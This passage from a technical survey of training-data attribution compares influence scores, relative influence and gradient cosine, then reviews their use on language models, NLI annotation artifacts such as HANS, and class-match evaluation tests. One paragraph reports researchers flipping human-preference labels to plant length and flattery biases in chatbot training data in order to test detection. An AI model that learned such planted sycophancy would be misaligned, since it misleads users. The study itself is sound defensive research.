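Two even simpler scores omit the Hessian, so they need only first derivatives and take far less computation. The gradient dot product is g_testᵀg_i, and the gradient cosine is that product divided by the lengths of both gradients.

Charpiat, Girard and colleagues (2021) arrived at this pair of scores in *Input Similarity from the Neural Network Perspective* while studying which inputs a network treats as alike. They defined the similarity of two inputs by how much the output for one changes when a small adjustment to the parameters is just enough to change the output for the other. This change depends on the dot product of the two outputs' gradients with respect to the parameters. Dividing the dot product by the lengths of both gradients gives a symmetric measure between −1 and 1.

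Charpiat and colleagues used gradients of the network's output, whereas influence functions use gradients of the loss. They were aligning building maps with satellite photographs, and their training labels were badly misplaced. They argued that once a network has finished training on such labels, the loss gradient at each example mostly reflects the remaining error in its label and points in a random direction. They used the output gradient instead because it doesn't depend on the label. Later work on attribution mostly kept the loss gradient but adopted their names for the scores.

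In two-class logistic regression, the cosine between two examples' loss gradients equals the cosine between their input features, with the sign flipped if their labels differ. This is almost the same as a variant that Koh and Liang built by removing both the loss factor and the Hessian from the influence score, and that variant tracked the full score poorly. In deep networks, where gradients run through many layers, the gradient cosine carries more information, and it did well in tests of whether retrieved examples share the test input's class.

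Relative influence also approaches the gradient cosine when damping is large. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025), which turned to the cosine after disappointing results with influence functions, derives this in an appendix. When the damping constant λ is much larger than the curvature, the inverse Hessian is approximately 1/λ times the identity matrix, so λ drops out and relative influence ranks the training examples as the gradient cosine does. Barshan and colleagues used damping of 0.1 for the CIFAR-10 network, so in any direction with curvature well below 0.1, their scores were close to comparing plain gradients.

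| Score | Formula | Uses the Hessian | Favours long training gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Influence score | g_testᵀH⁻¹g_i | Yes | Yes |
| θ-relative influence | g_testᵀH⁻¹g_i / ‖H⁻¹g_i‖ | Yes | No |
| ℓ-relative influence | g_testᵀH⁻¹g_i / √(g_iᵀH⁻¹g_i) | Yes | No |
| Gradient dot product | g_testᵀg_i | No | Yes |
| Gradient cosine | g_testᵀg_i / (‖g_test‖ ‖g_i‖) | No | No |

### What normalizing gives up

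A normalized score estimates how much an example could affect this prediction per unit of change to the model, rather than the effect of removing the example. In the model that estimates the mean of 1, 2, 3 and 10, the raw scores for the test value 5 were −3, −2, −1 and +6, while the θ-relative scores are −1, −1, −1 and +1. The model's single parameter can only move up or down, so normalizing leaves only the sign. Yet removing the 10 raises the test loss by 4, and removing any of the others lowers it by at most 0.5. Finding which value the prediction depends on most therefore requires the raw scores.

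Barshan and colleagues accept that high-loss examples can be just what a person debugging a model should see, and that a data scientist with suspect data may want both the raw and the relative rankings. They argue for relative influence on behalf of the end user, because an unusual or misclassified example that is returned again and again "does not inspire confidence in the model". This is an argument about how plausible the explanations seem. If one mislabelled image really does support hundreds of predictions, a user who loses confidence on seeing it has learned something true, which a list of typical, similar-looking examples would have hidden.

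Some important outliers can still score high after normalization. The four children in the hospital data mainly affected the weight of a feature that only children have. The child who was not readmitted moved that weight in the direction that helped the misclassified test child, and the other three moved it the opposite way. Their relative influence on the test child would probably still have been strong, positive for the child who was not readmitted and negative for the others, while their influence on adults would have shrunk.

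Barshan and colleagues ran no experiments to test whether people find the normalized lists more useful, and described a large user study as beyond the scope of their paper. They based their claim that the examples are more intuitive on their own reading of the lists.

Some researchers now use one method to find documents that resemble a query and another to estimate what removing a document would do. *Small edits, large models* (2026), which studies how advocates' edits to Wikipedia affect a language model's values, uses TrackStar, a normalized gradient similarity score, for the first task. For the second, it uses MAGIC, which differentiates through the whole training run.

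### Normalized scores for language models

Most recent work on language models still normalizes influence scores. Three papers from 2024 give the reasons, and two of them report opposite versions of the same problem.

A language model's loss on a text combines its losses on the individual tokens, the words or word pieces it predicts. TrackStar, the method introduced in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues, 2024), sums the gradients over all tokens. Long passages therefore have large gradients, and without normalization the method often returned long, irrelevant ones. *LESS* (Xia, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) averages over tokens instead. Averaging cancels much of the variation between tokens, so short answers had larger gradients and the dot product favoured them. Both papers solved the problem with cosine similarity,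 which ignores the size of the gradients. In these cases, large gradients had less to do with mislabelled data than with whether the token losses were summed or averaged.

In *What is Your Data Worth to GPT?*, Choe, Ahn and colleagues (2024) searched a billion tokens of web text for the passages behind a model's answers. Raw influence often returned outliers with large gradients, so they used ℓ-relative influence for these searches. They tested their scores by retraining, but only on much smaller models, and no comparable test supports the normalized lists for the large ones.

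Chang and colleagues measured the effect of normalizing on a model with 8 billion parameters, using 5,415 factual questions and 365 million web passages. They checked whether a passage stating the fact appeared among the top ten retrieved. They also trained the model for one further step on each retrieved passage and recorded how much the probability of the correct answer rose. All three scores below first scale each parameter's gradient by its typical size, which crudely approximates the Hessian. TrackStar adds a fuller approximation.

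| Score | Fact found in top ten | Rise in probability after one step |
|---|---|---|
| Dot product | 1.5% | 0.04 points |
| Cosine | 39.3% | 1.95 points |
| TrackStar | 51.5% | 2.11 points |

The last column surprised Chang and colleagues. Relative influence is designed to skip examples with a large effect on the whole model, and the one-step test doesn't penalize that effect, so normalizing should, if anything, have lowered the result. They concluded that normalizing also removes noise, meaning that many examples with long gradients were not influential even in the raw sense. At this scale, the trade-off between specific and influential examples seems milder than the mean example suggests, though taking one extra training step is not the same as removing a passage and retraining.

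Xia and colleagues tested the choice on a pool of about 270,000 instructions with answers. They trained a model on the 5 per cent that their method picked as closest to a target task.

| Target benchmark | Random 5% | Dot product | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions) | 46.5 | 47.3 | 50.2 |
| TydiQA (questions in nine languages) | 52.7 | 52.3 | 56.2 |
| BBH (reasoning tasks) | 38.9 | 37.4 | 41.5 |

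On two of the three benchmarks, selecting by dot product was worse than selecting at random. On average, the randomly selected texts were five to nine times as long as those selected by dot product.

By 2026 normalization had become routine. Sindlinger and colleagues mention in a footnote that they scale all gradients to length one so that outliers don't dominate. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026), which traces how language models learn grammar, applies the normalization of Barshan and colleagues to keep sentences with large gradients from dominating the others. *Influcoder* (2026) drops the inverse Hessian as unstable and uses only the cosine similarity between gradients.

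Normalizing treats each text as a single vector, so it can't correct for effects within the text. Chang and colleagues still found long or repetitive passages among TrackStar's results. Their model wrongly answered English when asked which language the word "Présent" belongs to, and one of the retrieved passages kept repeating a notice that an entry was available only in English and a few other languages. Choe and colleagues saw a similar problem with the test gradient. One of their models ended an answer about American healthcare with a garbled web address, and two of the top three results were mostly web addresses.

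The factor 1 − p also applies to each token of a text. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, taught a model invented facts so that they knew which documents were responsible for its answers. The trained model often predicted the decisive tokens in those documents with confidence, so their gradients were almost zero and the other tokens outweighed them. Yu and colleagues removed the factor by replacing the usual loss, −log p, with the negative log-odds, −log(p/(1 − p)). In one setting, where 50 documents taught each fact and the dataset also contained misleading lookalikes, the dot product found 1 per cent of the right documents. Changing the loss raised this to 35 per cent, and also counting only the ten highest-scoring tokens of each document raised it to 100 per cent. On an older benchmark of real facts, the new loss also improved the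 results of retraining for all three methods they tried, by up to 4.9 times.

Koh and Liang's estimates, by contrast, got worse without the factor. The two results are probably compatible, because the tests measure the effects of different removals. If 50 documents contain the same fact, deleting one of them changes almost nothing, so a score near zero is correct for leave-one-out removal but useless for finding all 50.

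A high cosine also doesn't guarantee that the retrieved text is related in meaning. In *Form Over Content In Gradient-Based Data Attribution Methods*, Kim, Jung and colleagues (2026) rewrote the questions of five benchmarks in seven answer formats, such as true or false, a choice of four letters, or structured data, and compared the gradients across eight language models. After correcting for noise, they found a cosine near 0.4 between datasets that shared a format but not a task, and near zero between the same questions in two different kinds of format. Similarly, the examples that Xia and colleagues' published selections contain for MMLU, whose answers are letters, include 3.7 times as many letter answers as expected from the pool. Kim and colleagues dispute Xia and colleagues' description of their method as finding examples that call for the same reasoning, but they don't dispute the gains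 in benchmark scores, since practice in the right format can raise a score by itself.

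## Text classifiers and annotation artifacts in natural language inference

Han and colleagues used influence scores to look for a pattern shared by many of a prediction's most influential training examples, and treated such a pattern as a clue to what the model had learned. They tried the idea on natural language inference (NLI), whose datasets already had a reputation for misleading regularities. An NLI model reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the premise entails the hypothesis (makes it definitely true), contradicts it, or leaves it open (labeled "neutral").

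### Clues in the hypotheses

For SNLI and MultiNLI (MNLI), the two main NLI datasets of the period, each crowd worker received a premise and wrote three hypotheses for it, one per label. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, trained a simple text classifier on the hypotheses alone. The task can't be done properly without reading the premise, yet the classifier labelled 67 per cent of SNLI and about 53 per cent of MNLI correctly. Always guessing the most common label would have scored about 35 per cent.

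The classifier had learned patterns in how the workers wrote hypotheses. Workers who needed a contradiction often wrote "nobody" or "never". For an entailed sentence, they often replaced a specific word such as "dog" with "animal", or deleted words from the premise. In SNLI, 8.8 per cent of entailed hypotheses consisted entirely of words from their premise, compared with 0.2 per cent of the others. Gururangan and colleagues called such patterns annotation artifacts. They stressed that the problem is in the distribution of examples, and that an artifact doesn't make any single example wrong. Deleting the examples that contain artifacts may not help. If the contradictions containing "no" were removed, the word would appear mostly in the other two classes and become a new artifact.

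McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, studied annotators' habit of writing hypotheses by deleting or rearranging the premise's words. They suspected that models learned to assume a premise entails any hypothesis built from its words. Among MNLI training pairs in which every hypothesis word occurs in the premise, 2,158 support this assumption and only 261 contradict it. In 133 of those 261, the premise contains a negation that the hypothesis lacks, so a model could learn a separate rule for negation and keep the assumption.

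To test models for this shortcut, McCoy and colleagues built HANS (Heuristic Analysis for NLI Systems), a diagnostic dataset of 30,000 sentence pairs generated from 30 templates. Every word of the hypothesis occurs in the premise, but only half of the templates produce entailed pairs. For example, "The doctor was paid by the actor" does not entail "The doctor paid the actor". A model that relies on lexical overlap will get only half of the pairs right.

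All four models that McCoy and colleagues tested on HANS, including BERT, which was among the best at the time, labelled almost every pair as entailment. Their accuracy on the non-entailed half was below 10 per cent in most cases, and BERT scored zero on pairs that swap subject and object. Crowd workers also found HANS difficult, but they were about equally accurate on entailed pairs (75 per cent) and non-entailed ones (77 per cent).

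McCoy and colleagues then added 30,000 newly generated pairs of the same kinds to the MNLI training set, making it about 8 per cent larger, and retrained the models. Most then did very well on HANS. When the researchers left some templates out of the added data, BERT learned a few of those anyway and failed others completely, so part of the improvement came from learning the templates. Still, changing the training data and observing the effect gave direct evidence that the data were largely responsible for the earlier failures.

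HANS can show that a model tends to rely on word overlap across many predictions. Han and colleagues argued that it cannot show how much the model relied on overlap in any one prediction, but they thought influence scores could.

### Comparison with saliency maps

Han and colleagues trained two BERT classifiers on 10,000 examples each, with the lower layers frozen. One classified sentences from film reviews as positive or negative, with 89.6 per cent accuracy. The other was an NLI model trained on MNLI pairs, with "neutral" and "contradiction" merged into "non-entailment". It reached 84.6 per cent accuracy on ordinary MNLI pairs. They explained the models' predictions on 50 film-review sentences and 30 HANS pairs covering all 30 templates.

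Han and colleagues first asked whether influence scores agreed with saliency maps. A saliency map scores words in the test input and an influence function scores training examples, so the two can't be compared directly. The researchers instead used the saliency scores to find the word that most supported the prediction, the word that most opposed it, and the word with the median score. They deleted each in turn, recomputed the influence scores, and measured how much of the list of most influential training examples stayed the same.

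| Word deleted | Sentiment, top 10 | Sentiment, top 100 | NLI, top 10 | NLI, top 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most supportive | 65.2% | 72.0% | 46.0% | 54.9% |
| Median | 84.2% | 89.1% | 79.3% | 84.0% |
| Most opposed | 75.6% | 82.4% | 33.0% | 40.9% |

Han and colleagues expected the list of influential training examples to change most when they deleted the word that most supported the prediction, since this should weaken the prediction or even reverse it. That happened for sentiment analysis, but for NLI, deleting the word that most opposed the prediction changed the list more.

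The tasks differed again in another comparison. Among training examples with the predicted label, those containing the most supportive word tended to have higher influence in the sentiment task, but not in NLI. Han and colleagues concluded that the two methods agree on sentiment, where single words often decide the answer, but disagree on NLI, where the answer depends on how words in two sentences relate.

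The table also supports the milder conclusion that the two methods largely agreed on which words mattered, though in NLI they disagreed about the direction of the effect. In both tasks, deleting the median word left about 80 to 90 per cent of the list intact, while deleting a word at either extreme changed it more. HANS sentences are also mostly short, so deleting one word can destroy the relation between premise and hypothesis, and a changed list may then be the correct response to a different problem. A disagreement between two methods also doesn't show which one is wrong.

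In *Combining Feature and Instance Attribution to Detect Artifacts*, Pezeshkpour, Jain and colleagues (2021) point out that every word of a HANS hypothesis also occurs in the premise. Even a perfect saliency map for a model that relied on overlap would therefore highlight every word of the hypothesis, and the pattern would not stand out. The pattern can be visible in the training set, where some hypotheses contain words that their premises lack.

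### The manager and the secretary

One of the HANS pairs has the premise "The manager was encouraged by the secretary" and the hypothesis "The secretary encouraged the manager". The model correctly predicted entailment. These are four of the six influential training pairs that Han and colleagues printed:

| Premise | Hypothesis | Label | Effect on the prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Because you're having fun. | Because you're having fun. | Entailment | Supports |
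| Inverse price caps. | Inward caps on price. | Entailment | Supports |
| Do it now, think 'bout it later. | Don't think about it now, just do it. | Entailment | Supports |
| H'm, yes, that might be, said John. | Yes, that might be the case, said John. | Non-entailment | Opposes |

None of these pairs is about managers or secretaries. Han and colleagues noticed that in all six, the premise and hypothesis share many words, and that some of the pairs reverse the order of phrases, as the test pair does. They suggested that the model might be relying on word overlap instead of having learned how a passive sentence relates to an active one.

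This is a reasonable guess, and it would have been hard to reach from a saliency map. But Han and colleagues used raw scores, which favour mislabelled examples, so some of these pairs may be on the list because their labels are odd rather than because of their overlap. "Inverse price caps" does not obviously entail "Inward caps on price", and John's remark seems to entail its near-copy even though the pair is labelled otherwise.

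### Measuring an artifact with a quadratic curve

To go beyond single cases, Han and colleagues turned the observation into a number. For one test pair, they computed every training pair's influence score s, expressed in standard deviations from the mean, and its lexical overlap. They then fitted a curve:

overlap ≈ a s² + b s + c

They reasoned that if the model relied on overlap, high-overlap training pairs should be common at both ends of the ranking, because the entailed ones would strongly support an entailment prediction and the non-entailed ones would strongly oppose it. The curve would then be U-shaped, with *a* positive. For an irrelevant feature, *a* should be near zero.

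The coefficients are small, so Han and colleagues reported them in thousandths. If overlap runs from 0 to 1, a coefficient of 3.3 thousandths adds only 0.003 to the expected overlap of a training pair one standard deviation from the mean, but 0.33 at ten standard deviations, because the score is squared. The measure therefore mostly reflects a few training pairs with extreme scores.

| Test pairs | Average coefficient for overlap | Average coefficient for negation |
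|---|---|---|
| HANS, model predicted entailment | 3.28 | |
| HANS, model predicted non-entailment | 3.30 | |
| 50 ordinary MNLI pairs | 0.65 | |
| HANS pairs before negating the hypothesis | 3.05 | −1.13 |
| The same pairs after negating the hypothesis | 0.53 | 0.27 |

The first two rows were almost equal, so Han and colleagues inferred that the model still detected the overlap when it predicted non-entailment. Ordinary pairs had a much lower coefficient, which they took to mean that the model relied less on overlap outside the artificial dataset. For the last two rows, they reversed the correct answer for entailed HANS pairs by adding a negation, for example by changing "the lawyers saw the professor" to "the lawyers did not see the professor". The overlap coefficient fell and the negation coefficient rose, which they interpreted as competition between two artifacts.

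The near-equality of the first two rows is less informative than it seems. In a model with two labels, the probabilities add up to one, so for any test pair the loss gradients for "entailment" and "non-entailment" point in opposite directions. Switching the label changes the sign of every standardized influence score, but squaring removes the sign, so the coefficient a stays the same. Since a cannot reflect which answer the model gave, two groups of similar sentences would be expected to have similar values of a whatever the model predicted. The linear coefficient b does capture direction, but the measure ignores it.

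The comparison with ordinary pairs is more informative. If high-overlap training pairs simply had long gradients, they would have extreme scores for every test input, and the U shape would appear whether or not overlap affected the prediction. The 50 ordinary pairs would then also have had a coefficient of around 3.3, but they averaged 0.65. The pattern therefore depends on the test pair, and long gradients alone can't explain it.

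The comparison leaves several other explanations open. Besides having full overlap, HANS pairs are short, use a small vocabulary and are generated from templates, and the training pairs with full overlap may well be short too. An influence score may also be high because the model represents two inputs in a similar way, even if the feature they share doesn't decide the label. The coefficient also depends on the spread of the scores. If the most influential training pairs have an overlap 0.3 above the average, the coefficient is about 0.003 when those pairs lie ten standard deviations from the mean score, but only 0.00075 when they lie twenty away. Part of the fivefold gap could therefore come from the shape of the score distribution. Han and colleagues did not test ordinary pairs with full overlap, which would have separated some of these explanations.

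The negation test is flawed because adding "did not" to a hypothesis also lowers its overlap with the premise. In "the lawyers did not see the professor", three of the seven words ("did", "not" and "see") do not occur in the premise, so the edit cut the test pair's overlap from 100 to 57 per cent. The overlap coefficient might therefore have fallen even if the model were insensitive to negation. The rise in the negation coefficient is better evidence, although 0.27 is small compared with the others.

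Han and colleagues wrote that finding an artifact among the most influential examples is necessary but not sufficient for concluding that the model exploited it, and they recommended the measure as a first step. They already knew which artifact to look for, because McCoy and colleagues had built HANS to expose it. Researchers can use the measure to test a suspicion about any feature that a program can compute, but they have to choose the feature themselves.

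### The 2021 re-test

A year later, Pezeshkpour, Jain and colleagues (2021), in *An Empirical Comparison of Instance Attribution Methods for NLP*, repeated the search for overlap with more test pairs and more methods. They also trained BERT on 10,000 MNLI pairs with two labels. From 1,000 random HANS pairs, they studied those that the model wrongly labelled as entailment, where overlap is most likely to have caused the answer. For each, they retrieved the most influential training pairs according to each method and measured the average overlap between premise and hypothesis. They computed the gradient-based scores for the last layer only.

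| Method | Overlap in the top example | Overlap in the top ten |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Similarity in a general-purpose sentence model | 0.39 | 0.41 |
| Raw influence | 0.43 | 0.44 |
| Gradient dot product | 0.43 | 0.44 |
| Relative influence | 0.55 | 0.56 |
| Gradient cosine | 0.55 | 0.56 |
| Similarity in the trained model's own embeddings | 0.56 | 0.57 |

An embedding is the list of numbers a model uses to represent an input, taken here from the layer just before the output. The two similarity rows use the distance between the embeddings of the test pair and the training pair.

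Raw influence scores, the kind Han and colleagues had used, did barely better than random choice. Normalizing the scores helped, but using the Hessian did not, since gradient cosine matched relative influence and the gradient dot product matched raw influence. Like Barshan and colleagues, Pezeshkpour and colleagues found that the same high-loss training examples tended to dominate the raw rankings for different test inputs.

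In the two similarity rows, a general-purpose sentence model that the researchers had not fine-tuned for this experiment retrieved pairs with no more overlap than chance. The same kind of search in the trained classifier's embeddings retrieved pairs with much more. The overlap therefore came from the classifier's training rather than from a general resemblance between HANS sentences and certain MNLI sentences. The classifier had learned to represent high-overlap pairs as similar to one another, as one would expect if it used overlap to choose the label.

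These results are hard to reconcile with the previous year's U-shaped curves. The quadratic fit includes the training pairs that most opposed a prediction and gives great weight to a few extreme scores, while the re-test averaged over the top-ranked pairs. Either difference could matter, but nobody has run both measures on the same model. The choice of layers is probably not the reason, because Pezeshkpour and colleagues found that scores computed over BERT's top five layers ranked the training examples much as last-layer scores did.

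The re-test weakens the claim that the pattern is a necessary condition. The misclassified HANS pairs are among the clearest cases researchers have of a model relying on overlap, yet their raw influence rankings show almost no excess overlap. A researcher who concluded from those rankings that the model did not rely on overlap would have been wrong.

High scores on this test should not count for too much either, because it rewards any method for returning examples with high overlap. Sorting the training set by overlap would score 1.00 without using the model. The best method's top examples had an overlap of 0.56, while the test pairs themselves had 1.00. By McCoy and colleagues' counts, a random sample of 10,000 MNLI pairs should contain about 55 entailed pairs with full overlap, enough to fill several lists of ten. The methods may have been right not to return only those, since a model can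 also learn the shortcut from thousands of pairs with partial overlap, but the test can't show whether they were.

Two methods can also do equally well on such a test and still give different explanations. Pezeshkpour and colleagues found only a modest correlation between the rankings from embedding similarity and those from gradients, although both retrieved pairs with about the same overlap. Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*, reached a similar result with newer language models, comparing 12 methods on 7 models and 5 tasks. They found low agreement between methods that use different kinds of information, such as gradients, embeddings and shared words. They suggest that such methods perform similarly in practice because the methods agree on which of two documents matters more, even though their rankings of the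 whole training set differ.

### Highlighting words inside the training examples

A list of influential examples leaves the reader to work out what they have in common. In their other 2021 paper, Pezeshkpour and colleagues tried to automate part of this by combining the two kinds of explanation that Han and colleagues had compared. Their method, training-feature attribution, retrieves influential training examples and then highlights the words that made them influential. One version uses the derivative of the influence score with respect to the training input, as Koh and Liang had done for the four children in the hospital data. Another trains a small classifier to separate the most influential examples from the least influential, then reports the words with the largest weights.

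They tested it on two known artifacts. The first was the ratings, such as "8/10", that appear in some IMDB film reviews. To confirm that their model used these ratings, they replaced each one in 100 test reviews with ten minus its value, and 34 per cent of the predictions flipped. A method then passed if its top five words included a rating. For the second artifact, tested on HANS, the top-ranked word in the retrieved training pair had to appear in both premise and hypothesis.

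| Method | IMDB ratings found | Shared word in HANS test |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 1.7% | 16.7% |
| Saliency on the test review (integrated gradients) | 78.0% | |
| Relative influence alone | 0.0% | 32.0% |
| Relative influence + gradients | 98.0% | 37.9% |
| Relative influence + integrated gradients | 78.0% | 39.5% |
| Relative influence + word classifier | 48.0% | |
| Embedding similarity + gradients | 84.0% | 71.6% |
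| Embedding similarity + integrated gradients | 53.0% | 80.9% |
| Embedding similarity + word classifier | 99.0% | |

(Integrated gradients is a saliency method that averages gradients along a path from an empty input to the real one.)

The best combinations clearly beat either method alone, but the weaker ones did not, and the ranking differed between the two artifacts. Embedding similarity with integrated gradients was the best method on HANS and one of the weaker ones on IMDB. Only someone who already knows the artifact can pick the right combination, which doesn't help in finding an unknown one. All of the IMDB test reviews also contained ratings, and all of the HANS pairs had full lexical overlap. Pezeshkpour and colleagues call this dependence on a well-chosen validation set the biggest caveat to their approach.

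They criticized Han and colleagues for assuming that the artifact was known in advance, and searched two datasets for unreported artifacts. One dataset was a collection of tweets labelled as hate speech, offensive or non-toxic. They noticed nothing unusual when they read the influential tweets for misclassified test tweets. The combined method returned the tokens "@", "white", "trash", "!", "you" and "is". To check these, they hid each token in the tweets that contained it and counted how many predictions changed. Hiding "white" changed 33.3 per cent of predictions, "you" 13.6 per cent, "is" 12.5 per cent and "!" 7.6 per cent, compared with 1.8 per cent for a random token. The model depended on these tokens, but not all of them are obviously artifacts. "White trash" is an insult, so a model that responds to those two words may be partly right.

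The other dataset was BoolQ, which asks yes-or-no questions about Wikipedia passages. Here the influential examples were useful on their own. For a misclassified question of the form "Is X the same as Y?", the top examples tended to have the same form. Pezeshkpour and colleagues then reworded the test questions to ask whether X and Y are the same, which should never change the answer but flipped 10 per cent of predictions. When they asked instead whether X is different from Y, every answer should have reversed, but only 23 per cent of predictions changed. The model's predictions evidently did not depend on the meaning of the question. This is probably the most convincing discovery of the period, because the researchers got the idea from the retrieved examples and then confirmed it with an experiment that didn't use influence scores.

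### Later searches for artifacts

Later work extended the idea to other kinds of data, mostly with planted artifacts. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* describes an image classifier for sheep and cows, trained on pictures in which the sheep had a red square in one corner. The model learned to use the square and often mistook sheep without it for cows. A standard saliency map of one of these misclassified sheep highlighted the animal, since the image contained no square. The most influential training image showed a sheep with a square, and a map of that image highlighted the square. This map pointed to the cause of the error, whereas retrieving a sheep with a square was unsurprising, because the researchers had added squares to the sheep pictures.

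The same paper includes a test on ordinary photographs. For 1,000 pairs of training and test images, the researchers kept only the 20 per cent of each training image's pixels that their map ranked highest, took one further training step, and measured the test loss. The loss fell by 0.078 on average, but rose by 0.083 when they kept a random 20 per cent instead. This suggests that the maps find parts of a training image that matter to the model, at least over a single step.

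In *Influence Tuning* (2021), Han and Tsvetkov used influence scores to correct a model. For each training example, their method compares the average influence of two groups of examples with the same label, one that shares an unwanted attribute with the training example and one that doesn't. If the attribute plays no part in the decision, the two averages should be close, so the method adds their difference to the training loss. Someone must first identify the attribute and label the examples for it.

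*Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions* (2025) applies influence scores to the data used to train chatbots on which of two answers people prefer. The researchers flipped some of the labels to introduce two biases, one toward long answers and one toward flattering ones. Influence scores detected the flipped labels better than every baseline. The researchers computed the scores against validation sets they had designed for each bias, so they too had to know in advance which biases to look for.

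By 2026, researchers could search for text artifacts and test whether a model used them without having to compute influence scores. In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) had a language model read training examples and propose surface patterns, each written as a short program that returns true or false for any input. They then used statistical tests to keep the patterns associated with a particular label. To check whether a classifier relied on a pattern, they had another language model rewrite inputs to remove it without changing the correct answer, and measured how far the probability of the associated label fell.

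On MNLI, this process produced ten patterns, including negation in the hypothesis and three forms of lexical overlap. A fine-tuned BERT relied on nine of them, including overlap, which supports what Han and colleagues had suspected. RoBERTa, a similar model with more extensive pretraining, relied on only six. Neither model used the pattern that combined "always" or "every" in the premise with "never" or "no" in the hypothesis, although it was strongly associated with the label (an odds ratio of about 10). An artifact that is prominent in a dataset may therefore have no effect on a model trained on it.

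The rewriting test may overstate the role of any one pattern, because removing a pattern can change other properties of a sentence and Ravuru and Srivastava often removed several patterns at once. In a check of 100 rewritten inputs, 94 kept their correct label. The search also covers only patterns that a short program can detect, which excludes most differences of topic or style, though a person reading influential training examples could still notice them.

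## Do the retrieved examples make sense? Class-match tests and comparison with simple similarity

The overlap re-test worked because researchers already knew which shortcut the classifier used. For most predictions no such cause is known, so a general test of influence scores needs another standard. The simplest is whether a retrieved training example has the label the model predicted. *Evaluation of Similarity-Based Explanations* (Hanawa, Yokoi and colleagues, 2020) built two tests on this idea, and raw influence scores did badly on both.

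### Three minimum requirements

Hanawa and colleagues studied explanations that justify a prediction by pointing to similar cases, such as calling an image a cat because it resembles training images of cats. They set aside explanations that show harmful examples or counterexamples. A method had to pass three tests:

- **Model randomization.** The researchers rank the training examples once with the trained model and once with a model whose parameters are random. A method that returns the same ranking both times is ignoring the model, so the correlation between the two rankings should be close to zero.
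- **Identical class.** The top-ranked training example must have the label that the model predicted for the test input.
- **Identical subclass.** The researchers randomly sort the original classes into two groups and train a model to tell the groups apart. The top-ranked example must come from the same original class as the test input. If cats and frogs are both in group A, a frog doesn't count as support for a cat.

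The tests covered two image, two text and two tabular datasets, using logistic regression and mostly small neural networks. Each test used 500 sampled inputs per model and was repeated ten times. All the gradient-based scores passed the randomization test. Comparing raw pixels or words failed it automatically because that doesn't use the model. The test is easy to pass, though, since even a random ranking of the training examples would pass.

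The other two tests separated the methods much more. The table gives the average share of test inputs for which each method succeeded.

| Method | Identical class | Identical subclass |
|---|---|---|
| Influence score | 0.372 | 0.309 |
| Relative influence | 0.779 | 0.659 |
| Gradient dot product | 0.701 | 0.403 |
| Gradient cosine | 0.996 | 0.753 |
| Cosine similarity in the last hidden layer | 0.888 | 0.636 |
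| Cosine similarity of the raw inputs | 0.669 | 0.621 |

Influence scores did no better than chance on several of the neural networks. The top-ranked example had the right class 9 per cent of the time for handwritten digits and 10 per cent for CIFAR-10, which both have ten classes, and 24 per cent for news headlines, which have four.

Hanawa and colleagues traced the failures to a few training examples with very large gradients, which repeatedly got the highest unnormalized scores for test inputs of every class. One test headline reported that John Kerry had widened his lead in a California poll, and the model correctly classified it as world news. The top example by influence was a sports story about the death of a Greek judoka. Gradient cosine returned a headline about a poll in which George Bush led Kerry by two points. Comparing the words of the headlines, without any model, returned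 the same headline.

Dividing by gradient length solved most of the problem. Relative influence raised the success rate from 9 to 82 per cent on the digit network and from 24 to 100 per cent on the news network. On the CIFAR-10 network it rose only from 10 to 12 per cent, while gradient cosine reached 99 per cent. The version of relative influence tested differs from gradient cosine only in using the inverse Hessian, so the inverse Hessian or its approximation must be responsible for that gap.

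Influence scores also reached only 26 per cent on the class test for a logistic regression that classified digits. Koh and Liang had found that the formula's estimates closely matched the results of retraining for a model of that kind. A score can therefore fail the class test and still be a good estimate of the effect of removing an example.

### Why gradient cosine matches the class

For logistic regression, Hanawa and colleagues showed that gradient cosine splits into two factors:

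gradient cosine = cos(r_test, r_i) × cos(x_test, x_i)

Here x is the input and r is the residual, the model's probabilities minus a vector with 1 for the labelled class and 0 for the rest. The residual is negative for the labelled class and positive for the others. Two examples with the same label therefore have residuals with the same signs, so the first factor can be negative only when the labels differ.

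Suppose a model gives a test input probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 for three classes and predicts the first. The residual is (−0.3, 0.2, 0.1). A training example of the first class with probabilities 0.5, 0.1 and 0.4 has the residual (−0.5, 0.1, 0.4), which has a cosine of 0.87 with the test residual. A training example of the second class with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 has the residual (0.6, −0.7, 0.1), and its cosine is −0.89. When the input features are never negative, as with pixels or word counts, the similarity between them can't be negative either, so the second example can't rank above the first.

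The near-perfect class score is thus largely built into the formula, which uses both the predicted and training labels. A method that picked an arbitrary training example with the predicted label would score 1.000 without explaining the prediction. The subclass test is more informative because the model never sees the subclass labels. Hanawa and colleagues found that the residual factor alone did about as well as chance on this test.

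Gradient cosine's lead on the subclass test is smaller, at 0.753 against 0.621 for raw inputs. On the CIFAR-10 network it succeeded 43 per cent of the time, compared with 31 per cent for comparing pixels and an expected 20 per cent or so for picking at random from the correct group, if each group held five classes. The network may be partly responsible for the low success rate, since no method can retrieve a subclass that the model doesn't distinguish. When the researchers plotted the models' internal representations, the subclasses formed fairly clear clusters for digits but only vague ones for CIFAR-10.

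### What a class match leaves open

A matching class makes an explanation plausible, but Jacovi and Goldberg argue that researchers should evaluate faithfulness explicitly and separately from plausibility. An explanation can fail the class test because it is faithful. Under Koh and Liang's formula, a photograph of a dog could help a model recognize a fish, but it would fail the test because the classes differ.

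K and Søgaard (2021), in *Revisiting Methods for Finding Influential Examples*, make a general objection to the class-match test. To learn which images contain cats, a model also needs images without cats, and those may be just as important to the rule it learns. The most influential example for a "cat" prediction could therefore reasonably be an image without a cat. They argue that the subclass test is misleading for similar reasons.

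They also give a counterexample to a related test, which requires a method to return the original training example when the test input is a copy of it. In their drawing, a triangle lies well inside its class's region and a plus sign of the same class lies near the boundary. Removing the triangle barely moves the boundary, while removing the plus sign moves it a lot, so the plus sign has more influence on the prediction for the triangle than the triangle itself does.

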